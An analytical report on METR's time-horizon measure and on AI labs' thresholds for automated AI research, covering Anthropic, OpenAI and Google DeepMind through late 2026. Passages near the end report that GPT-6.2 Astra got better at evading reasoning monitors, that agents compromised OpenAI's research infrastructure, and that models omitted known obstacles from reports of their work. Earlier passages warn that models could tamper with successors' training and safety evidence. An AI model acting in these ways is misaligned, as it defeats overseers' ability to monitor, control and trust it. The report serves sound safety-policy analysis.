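A time horizon measures a model's ability in human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. A time horizon is a number that outsiders can check, whereas developers decide for themselves what terms such as "meaningful" help or "country-wide change agent" mean. Anthropic once used task length as an early warning in its safety framework, and in May 2026 a critic of OpenAI proposed halting development at a fixed horizon.

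### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

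Professionals with relevant expertise and an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, without prior knowledge of the particular project. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) They had no human timings for 21 tasks, so they used researchers' estimates. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

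The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half.

Suppose a model has h = 4 hours and β = 0.7. Since exp(−0.7) is about one half, each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds of success.

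| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is therefore about one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon would be two and a half minutes.

According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures a task's difficulty, and models usually finish several times faster than people do. It is therefore not the length of time a model can work unattended, as people often assume. At a model's 50% horizon, the success rate also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

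### Horizons and doubling times

GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). They trust this trend more than any single model's horizon, because a task set that happens to be easy for models raises all their horizons together.

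In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 was 165 days (129 to 211) on the old suite and 131 days on the new one.

METR's estimates for individual models were becoming less precise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. The estimate for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. She wrote that the suite had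 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that the model had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Because so few tasks remained that the model failed, a handful of results could change the estimate substantially.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

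Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's next revision on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about one working week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

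A working week is about 40 hours, well beyond the old 16-hour limit, so the new tasks restored some of the measurement range METR had lost. But if that doubling time held, the best models would reach 160 hours about seven months after Astra, and METR would need longer tasks again.

### Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

In May 2025 Anthropic had two thresholds for automated AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic considered both thresholds ruled out if it could show that a model had not reached an easier checkpoint. A model would reach the checkpoint if it could complete "a wide range" of software engineering tasks, each two to eight hours long, without human help.

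By the time it reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 security standard. It would also publish a progress update and begin testing for the full thresholds, but it would not have to stop anything.

The checkpoint's wording doesn't specify a success rate, and when a model passed it depends on which rate is used. At 50%, Claude Opus 4.5 was in the middle of the range by late 2025, and Opus 4.6 was probably above it in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put Opus 4.5 at about an hour and Opus 4.6 at two to three hours, just inside the range. The checkpoint also specifies "a wide range" of tasks, a condition that a horizon fitted to one suite only partly addresses.

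By then Anthropic already had ASL-3 security in place, so the checkpoint's main practical requirement was out of date. Anthropic still had to test for the full thresholds, but the checkpoint could no longer help with that, because a model that has passed it may still be far from replacing a researcher. In the company's July 2026 policy, neither branch of the AI research threshold (replacing Anthropic's researchers or doubling the pace of progress) involves task length.

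The checkpoint worked roughly as an early warning should. It let Anthropic skip a difficult judgement while models were clearly too weak, and it stopped being useful once that was no longer clear. But Anthropic had no second, longer duration to use next, so it went directly from an easily measured threshold to ones that depend much more on its own judgement.

### Proposals for a stopping point

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, published in May 2026, proposes that developers halt when an independent body judges that METR's 50% horizon has passed two months. It argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, which depends partly on a fivefold acceleration of progress, would take effect too late and has no agreed measure. The paper proposes two months because a good researcher working without AI might need about that long to write a paper that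 a leading machine-learning conference would accept. It calls the number somewhat arbitrary and considers it more important to have a concrete commitment in advance.

The critique expressed hope for roughly two years to prepare. At 167 working hours per month, the two-month line is 334 hours, or about three doublings from Astra's 40 hours. If the trend holds steady at 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach that line about 11 months after Astra's release, in August 2027, which suggests there was less time to prepare than expected.

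Kwa and colleagues had earlier singled out a horizon of one month (167 working hours) for forecasting, not as a trigger. They reasoned that new employees typically start to be useful after about a month, so a model with that horizon might be able to learn its way around a project as an employee does. They could not rule out that such a system would be capable of catastrophic harm, even at 50% reliability. One month is therefore a reasonable candidate threshold for a compulsory review, though the comparison with new employees is an analogy and not evidence that anything changes at 167 hours.

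### Whose time counts

METR also tested models on a small set of real problems from its own code. Contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as its maintainers did. A repair that takes a maintainer half an hour could therefore count as a task of two and a half to nine hours if contractors' times are used. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict and were lower than the maintainers' times would suggest.

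METR accepts this and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. That reference person is clear, but most readers imagine a different one when they hear that a model can do a week of expert work. The choice also affects when models reach a threshold. If horizons double every 3.6 months, multiplying a task's length by 5 to 18 delays the date at which models reach it by about 8 to 15 months.

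The two-month proposal mixes the two kinds of time. A good researcher writing a paper usually knows the field and has the tools set up, while METR would measure how long the work takes a capable newcomer. The newcomer would need more than two months, so a model could reach METR's two-month mark before it could write the paper. The newcomer would probably take much less than five times as long as the researcher, because newcomers catch up during a long project, but no experiment has measured the difference.

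### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on this kind of task, so horizons may rise faster than the ability to do ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on the messier ones. METR later found that performance also dropped substantially when it scored the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

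The best reply is that the trend was similar for messier and tidier tasks in 2025. If that continued, models would lag on real work by a roughly constant number of months, and a threshold could allow for that lag. But even METR's messier tasks were fairly tidy. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reported.

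Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how models perform on real research work inside two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts.

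These ratios need some caution because Naam estimated the METR figures from a different index of capability instead of using direct measurements. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. METR's curve assumes that success approaches 100% on very short tasks, but some office requests fail at any length because the instructions are wrong or someone forgot to grant access. If more than a fifth of even the shortest requests fail for such reasons, a model has no 80% horizon. Even so, a gap this large is good evidence that a horizon on METR's suite does not measure the amount of ordinary work a company could hand over.

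### Half the time or four fifths

The right success rate depends on what the threshold is for. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only 50%, or much less. A company that wants to replace an employee needs a higher rate, unless the work is easy to check. The 50% horizon is four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, so at the current doubling time, models would reach a threshold about seven to nine months later if it used 80% instead of 50%.

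METR publishes both 50% and 80% time horizons and finds that they grow at similar rates. It does not publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A law that required near-perfect reliability would therefore depend on the estimates with the weakest data.

### Few timings for long tasks

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically had about four human attempts per task. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks whose timings were unavailable or that it considered invalid, often because too few people succeeded. Cotra notes that such guesses are more common for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

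Another problem is that failed attempts did not count towards a task's length. On the longer tasks in the original study, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. When half of the professionals fail a task, the successful times understate its difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failures into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than others, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

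The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, because most such errors affect all models alike. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would affect some models more than others. Those tasks would then look too short, and the growth in horizons would look slower than it is.

Equal multiples of time also may not be equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for models and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take experts 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. This is a serious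 objection to claims that ability is growing exponentially, but it matters less for a threshold, which only needs models above the line to be more capable than models below it. Nguyen and Fithian found a roughly steady relationship outside the flat stretch, so a line at several hours should separate models by ability more reliably than one at ten minutes. Their data cannot show whether the relationship holds at two months.

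Better data for such long tasks would take a lot of human time. If four people each spent two months on a single task, they would work 1,336 hours in total, more than half the human time in the whole original study. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from models' results, after calibrating the prediction on tasks that people have done. That might work well for new tasks of similar length to the calibration tasks. But for tasks longer than any of those, the human times would be extrapolated from models' performance, which removes much of the reason for measuring against people.

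### Duration as a legal or policy trigger

A statute that set a threshold of "a time horizon of one month" would also have to specify the type of work, the experience of the people timed, the success rate and the version of the task suite. The version would be the hardest to specify. If the law fixed a suite, models might soon outgrow it, as they outgrew the January 2026 suite by May. If it referred to METR's latest figures, METR could change who was covered by revising its tasks or correcting an error, such as the curve-fitting mistake it corrected in March 2026.

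The law would also need a rule for uncertainty. Suppose the line were 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, estimated at 12 hours with an interval of 5.3 to 66, would fall below it on the central estimate. Under a rule-out standard, it would count as above the line because the evaluator could not exclude 40 hours. The choice of rule alone would therefore make a difference of almost two doublings, or about six months of progress.

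Someone would also have to do the measuring. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, which is short enough to fit before a release, but METR has limited staff and doesn't measure every model. In 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon. A developer facing a halt would have a reason to test its own model with poor tools or too little computation, so the critique's requirement for an independent judge is at least as important as its two-month figure.

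Expert working time is a poor basis for thresholds on weapons or persuasion. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work, and a long horizon in software is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone grow a virus. Working time suits automated AI research much better because much of that work is software, although the November results on judgement show how much the current tasks leave out.

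The case for using a time horizon to require a review is fairly strong. The trend is steady enough for officials to prepare in advance, and if the horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the review happens about four months early or late. If the horizon were used to require a halt, the same error could stop a company for months without good reason or let a dangerous model through. A horizon should therefore at most start an inquiry into whether a halt is needed.

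## Replacing an AI researcher as a threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set a capability threshold for models that can do the work of their own research staff. In March 2025 Anthropic created a separate threshold for a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher. By the time it dropped that threshold in February 2026, its task-based tests could no longer rule out that a model had reached it, and the company was relying on surveys of its staff. OpenAI's threshold concerns how much a model helps researchers, and in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first released model to reach it. In the same week, OpenAI published figures showing that its agents completed fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

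### Why AI research has its own threshold

Until April 2025, OpenAI assessed self-improvement as part of a broader category called model autonomy, which also covered a model's ability to act for long periods without direction and to keep itself running outside the developer's control. OpenAI then gave self-improvement its own thresholds and moved the rest to its list of subjects for further research. It argued that automated research could cause a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" with results that might be impossible to remedy.

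Such an acceleration would lead models to reach every other threshold sooner. It would also weaken safety rules based on fixed periods of time. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, for example, called for a new full assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. If research ran at five times its usual speed, those six months would bring as much progress as two and a half years at the usual speed.

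A model that does AI research also works on its own successors. Anthropic warns that systems used widely inside AI companies could manipulate the training of later systems and the evidence about their safety. If models eventually write much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments, the company will have to consider whether the models tampered with it.

OpenAI is trying to build an automated researcher, unlike a model that helps novices make weapons. In *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, OpenAI said it aimed to create one by March 2028, partly because the same system could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. It acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was at the same time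 calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

This gives developers mixed incentives when they apply the threshold. Admitting that a model has crossed it may bring new duties and criticism, but it also shows investors and recruits that the company is close to a goal it has announced. For biological weapons, only the incentive not to admit a crossing is likely to matter much.

### Three reference persons

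| | Anthropic: AI R&D-4 (March 2025) | OpenAI: High (April 2025) | Google DeepMind: automation level 1 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference person | An entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | A "highly performant mid-career research engineer" for every OpenAI researcher | Any team of researchers at Google that works on improving AI capabilities |
| Relation | Replaces | Assists | Replaces |
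| Extent | All of the person's work | An equivalent impact | All of the team's work |
| Baseline | None stated | The researchers' position in 2024 | None stated |
| Cost | No limit stated | No limit stated | About the same as the team's |

Anthropic previously had a single threshold that a model would cross if it could either replace an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerate progress. Version 2.1 split this into AI R&D-4, for replacing the researcher, and AI R&D-5, for dramatic acceleration. AI R&D-4 required the ASL-3 security standard and an "affirmative case", a written argument that Anthropic had identified the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states.

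"Remote-only" means that a model can meet the threshold without being able to carry a server or attend a meeting in person. The threshold is still demanding, even for an "entry-level" researcher, because the model must "fully automate" the work. That includes understanding vague instructions, noticing that an experiment has gone wrong and keeping a project going for weeks.

OpenAI chose an engineer rather than a scientist as the assistant. A research engineer mostly builds and runs what is needed to test an idea, so a model could reach the High threshold even if people still came up with all the ideas. The 2024 baseline serves the same purpose as the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's biology threshold.

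Google DeepMind's phrase "any team" could mean that a model must be able to replace every team, or that replacing one is enough. The difference is large, because some teams do routine evaluation work while others decide what the next generation of models should look like. A team could be harder to replace than a single researcher because its work includes dividing up tasks and settling disagreements. But it could also be easier, because many copies of a model can work together and compensate for one another's mistakes.

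### Why assistance and replacement come apart

A model can reach the entry-level researcher and mid-career engineer thresholds in either order, even though the engineer is more senior.

Suppose every researcher at a company works all day with a model that completes 70% of its tasks quickly and cheaply, but needs a person to define the tasks and catch the failures. The model may well have the same impact as a good engineering assistant, but it replaces no one. Now suppose another model can do everything an entry-level researcher does, but needs so much computation that the company can run only ten copies. This model crosses Anthropic's threshold but has little effect on a staff of a thousand.

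The second model would probably become cheaper, which is the best argument for taking a threshold based on a junior researcher seriously. A company that can replace one entry-level researcher can run as many copies of the replacement as its computers allow. Ten thousand copies, even at a junior level, could change how the company works in a way that one more recruit would not. The copies would also need computers for their experiments, so research would speed up by less than their number suggests.

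The two kinds of threshold also require different evidence. To show that a model can replace a researcher, a developer has to show that it lacks no important ability, which becomes harder the more closely anyone looks at the job. Showing that a model assists researchers requires an estimate of what they would have achieved without it. This is difficult in an organisation where everyone has used AI for two years, because there is no control group.

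### Anthropic's task suites and staff surveys

As with biological weapons, Anthropic had to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, even allowing for foreseeable improvements in fine-tuning and tools. At first, the checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour software tasks was enough to do this. The company also tested models on a suite of AI research problems, such as making a program run faster on specialised chips, and decided in advance which scores would mean it could not rule the threshold out.

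Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, roughly reached those scores, according to its system card. Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of the automated tests in February 2026. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speed-up on the chip task with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set of tools, but less than half that with the standard tools. Scores on a fixed test therefore depended partly on how much effort Anthropic had put into the tools around the model.

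Anthropic accepted that passing these tests did not show that a model could do the job, because the tests covered only short, well-defined parts of it. It instead consulted members of its technical staff who used the models.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 18 | 16 |
| What they judged | Whether the model could completely automate an entry-level, remote-only research or engineering role | Whether better tools could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months |
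| Number who thought so | 0 | 0 |
| Median estimate of added productivity | 100% | 100% |
| Mean estimate of added productivity | 220% | 152% |

The question for Opus 4.6 fit the policy better because it covered what the model might do with foreseeable improvements as well as what it could already do. It was also harder to answer, because people had to forecast the results of engineering work that nobody had done.

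The samples were small. If one in ten of the staff Anthropic might have asked believed that Opus 4.5 could do the job, a random sample of 18 would still have had about a 15% chance of including none of them. But the main problem would remain even with a larger survey, because the threshold is about what a model can do, not how many people believe it can. One researcher in a field that suits the model could be right when everyone else is wrong. Colleagues also talk to each other, so their 18 answers may provide much less evidence than 18 independent answers would.

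Staff also have an interest in the result. Many own shares in the company, and few would want to conclude that a product could replace their junior colleagues. In this case the pressure to answer no was probably moderate, because the consequences of a yes were fairly small. Anthropic already had ASL-3 security in place. It had also promised, when it released Opus 4.5, to write sabotage risk reports for later models that clearly surpassed Opus 4.5. Those reports would supply most of the affirmative case even if Anthropic did not find that the models had crossed the threshold.

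The productivity estimates are less reliable than the answers about replacement. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with the tools. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. A few very high estimates also pulled the mean for Opus 4.5 above the median.

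Even so, the two sets of answers illustrate that a model may help researchers a great deal without being able to replace one. A gain of 100% means that a person gets twice as much done, roughly what a capable full-time assistant might contribute. Taken at face value, the typical respondent's answer in November 2025 described something close to OpenAI's High threshold, a year before OpenAI rated a released model High. Yet none of the respondents thought that the model could replace the most junior researcher. The comparison is loose because Anthropic surveyed mainly heavy users, whereas OpenAI's threshold refers to every researcher.

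A more direct test would give a model the same assignments, access and supervisor as a real new employee for three months, and have people outside the team compare the results. Each trial would take a few months of a supervisor's time. It would also last longer than the gap between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the company might have moved on to another model before it had the results.

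### What happened to the entry-level criterion

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer mentioned an entry-level researcher. Its threshold for automated research referred instead to the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers". Anthropic's working definition was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

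Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic replaced that definition with the two tests it still uses: full substitution for its research staff and dramatic acceleration of progress. Revisions up to July 2026 kept the substitution test and made the acceleration test stricter.

| Date | Whose work the model must do |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | One entry-level, remote-only researcher |
| February 2026 | No particular person in the working definition; large, top-tier teams in the general description |
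| April to July 2026 | All of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, as one of two ways to cross |

The change raised the replacement threshold from replacing the most junior researcher to replacing the entire research staff. This leaves a wide gap in which models might replace the junior researchers, and then most of the engineers, without meeting the new replacement threshold.

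In version 3.0, Anthropic explained that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold or what safeguards the model would then need. It therefore asked developers to make strong arguments for safety instead of assigning each model a numbered level. Its experience with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 supports this explanation, since the company had a criterion that sounded precise but applied it by asking fewer than twenty employees.

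Anthropic kept much of the old requirement but moved it to another part of the policy. Version 2.1 called for an argument about misaligned goals when a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has asked for a similar argument under its separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage. This fits the danger better, because a model that couldn't do a researcher's job could still sabotage the company's training code if it had access to it, and without access even a model that could do the job would pose little risk of this kind.

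Anthropic also introduced a trigger based on use. Its published risk reports must cover any internal model that the company deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Managers can tell whether they are using a model this way much more easily than they can judge whether it could replace a researcher. But the trigger gives little advance warning, because the company decides to trust the model before using it this way.

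Anthropic's plans for the new automated research threshold are more demanding than those for the old one. They include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and external review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole adopt controls strong enough that even a company's chief executive could not easily get round its internal rules on using the models.

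The entry-level researcher threshold, now removed, had imposed a duty at an earlier stage, though it was not easy to measure. Anthropic has acknowledged since version 3.0 that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter requirements. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic repeats the suggestion but adds no such threshold for automated research.

### OpenAI's research intern

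In its September post, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of creating an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern is a corporate goal, not a capability threshold, so reaching it triggered no safeguards.

The intern falls well short of Anthropic's entry-level researcher because people define its tasks and direct its work, while an entry-level employee has to do some of that alone. OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities, chose which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up or pause a system.

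The post gave unusually detailed evidence of how a leading developer uses its models. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday its research staff worked. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working hours. Ranked by use, the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

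OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, rated none of the three models in that family High for self-improvement. Measured by hours of work, OpenAI's staff had the equivalent of one assistant each by June and about three each by August, but OpenAI did not interpret the High threshold in terms of hours. That seems right, since an hour of an agent's running time may produce a day's work or nothing.

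Other signs of progress in the September post are suggestive but hard to interpret. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. Attendance fell at the office hours where teams helped researchers troubleshoot experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This is decent evidence that agents had taken over part of a helpful engineer's work, because researchers had no obvious reason to stop asking for help unless they were getting it elsewhere.

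### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement and that Sol did not. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has deployed externally at that level, which does not rule out an earlier internal model reaching it. OpenAI had not given the High rating to GPT-6 Astra, which it released three days before announcing the research intern.

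In the system card, OpenAI separates the evaluations it used to assess High self-improvement from others that it treats as informational. The card has no separate set of evaluations for Critical self-improvement, although it has one each for biology and cybersecurity. Critical requires either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a sustained fivefold acceleration of progress. OpenAI may have thought both were too far away to need their own tests, but such a set would help outsiders see how far the model is from the Critical threshold.

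Tests of a model working alone cannot show whether it meets the High threshold, because the threshold is defined by the model's impact on every researcher. Someone has to judge how much a model with a given level of skill would help a particular research staff, which has its own working habits and shortages.

The finding created almost no new formal duties. For High self-improvement, the OpenAI framework requires only security controls at its High standard. Both GPT-6.2 models already needed those controls because of their High ratings in biology and chemistry, and their Critical ratings in cybersecurity required additional controls. The framework describes the High threshold mainly as a deadline for OpenAI to make significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical.

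OpenAI nevertheless reported applying its strongest safeguards yet to both models. It had also strengthened internal safety and security against misuse by people and unauthorised behaviour by the models. Because Sol received these safeguards too, Astra's self-improvement rating cannot be the reason for all of them. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for stating the rating openly and considers the extra monitoring and alignment checks "not nothing", but he does not expect them to be enough when it matters most.

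OpenAI's own results partly support his doubt. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This is especially concerning in a research assistant, which works inside the company on its code, with few outsiders watching. On 20 July OpenAI had temporarily shut down a system it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

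The rating also applies to one model at a time, while the risk comes from the research organisation as a whole. In August, after OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of the model's cyber abilities, the computation going to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that the company analysed fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved computation to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. If OpenAI halted development of a future model that reached Critical for self-improvement, computation could similarly move to models just below the threshold, which could continue to do research.

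### What OpenAI's agents could and could not do

On 18 November, the day after the release, OpenAI published a second instalment of its data, subtitled "The jagged frontier". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that, of the tasks researchers gave the company's agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on agents, and the median researcher spent $2,400, four times the August figure.

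These figures predate the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and cover whatever agents researchers were using in October, so they do not measure that model alone. They do help show how OpenAI interprets High. A mid-career engineer who specialised in serving models and failed at three quarters of the work would soon lose their job. If OpenAI's agents had similar strengths and weaknesses in November, the company must have been judging their overall impact rather than whether they matched an engineer at every skill. The threshold's wording supports this interpretation.

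The 46% success rate covers only the tasks researchers chose to give agents, so it doesn't measure the share of a researcher's work that agents can do. Researchers presumably keep back many tasks they expect an agent to fail, which biases the rate upward. High-level planning, for example, made up a minimal fraction of agents' output in the September data. The rate can also be biased downward, because trying an agent on a hopeless task takes a researcher very little effort. As agents improve, people will give them harder work, which holds the success rate down even when ability is rising.

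OpenAI's method adds some uncertainty. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The true success rates are lower if failures are easier to miss than successes, perhaps because a plausible result contains a hidden error. The category "researcher" also included managers and people who build infrastructure.

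### Doing the tasks without holding the job

Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, described GPT-6 Astra monitoring its own experiments, finding and fixing problems, and starting again. It called this "basically what you would pay a junior AI Engineer to do", at $200 to $1,000 a day. The comparison is fair for that part of the job, which is also where OpenAI's agents did best, but whether such a model could hold the job depends on how well it does the other parts.

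The following table shows how the two can diverge, using invented hours for a working week and OpenAI's success rates. The rate for two-to-four-hour tasks stands in for the rate on general research work.

| Work | Hours a week | Completed by the agent alone | Hours completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 10 | 79% | 7.9 |
| General research tasks | 22 | 46% | 10.1 |
| Code that serves models | 8 | 25% | 2.0 |
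| Total | 40 | 50% | 20.0 |

The agent finishes half of the week's work, but nobody knows in advance which half. Suppose the week consists of ten four-hour tasks and a person needs half an hour to check each one. People then spend 20 hours on the unfinished tasks and 5 hours on checking, for a total of 25 hours instead of 40. A company with eight junior researchers could manage with five. The agent would have removed three jobs, but it would not have met Anthropic's old threshold because it could not do any one researcher's whole job.

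The saving depends heavily on how long the checks take. If each took two hours, checking would use up the 20 hours saved and the company would still need all eight people. The reliability of an agent's reports can therefore matter as much as its success rate. When a junior employee reports what did not work, a supervisor can go straight to the problem instead of having to inspect everything. OpenAI reported that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work, which is a serious fault in an employee even if the work has improved.

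A model can need help and still meet the threshold. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, but supervisors also step in when a new employee gets stuck. Knowing when to ask for help distinguishes a competent junior employee. A count of interventions does not measure this, because it treats an agent that stopped to ask a sensible question the same as one that a researcher happened to catch going wrong.

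A model might also keep falling short of the job however much it improves, because the job changes as agents take over parts of it. Once agents monitor the training runs, nobody hires a junior researcher to do that, and the job shifts to the tasks agents still do badly. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. Anthropic's old threshold did not specify which year's version of the job it meant, so a literal reader in late 2026 could compare a model with a junior researcher who spends the day directing other models. OpenAI's 2024 baseline avoids this problem. A replacement threshold could do the same by listing what an entry-level researcher did in a particular year.

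Cost limits can also change the result. Suppose that replacing a junior researcher who costs $1,000 a day took $2,400 of agents a day. OpenAI's median researcher was spending that much in October, though on assistance rather than replacement. The model would fall within Anthropic's current limit of five times the human cost, which Anthropic applies to its whole research staff. It would arguably fail Google DeepMind's requirement of about the same cost until prices fell by a little more than half.

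OpenAI's figures therefore make it plausible that a model can do a large part of a junior researcher's work without being able to replace the researcher. They do not show that agents could do "most" of that work by October 2026, because the tasks were short and researchers had chosen which ones to hand over. But the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled in seven months. A threshold that requires full replacement would be among the last measures to reflect such a change, because a model crosses it only when it can do the hardest parts of the job. Research can speed up and opportunities for sabotage can grow long before then.

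## The pace of AI progress as a threshold

A developer can also measure automated research by how much faster AI improves than it did when people did the work. Anthropic's threshold is twice that earlier pace, and OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a fivefold acceleration. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Later that month OpenAI published data in which one measure of progress had sped up about sevenfold, but this is weak evidence that a model has met OpenAI's threshold.

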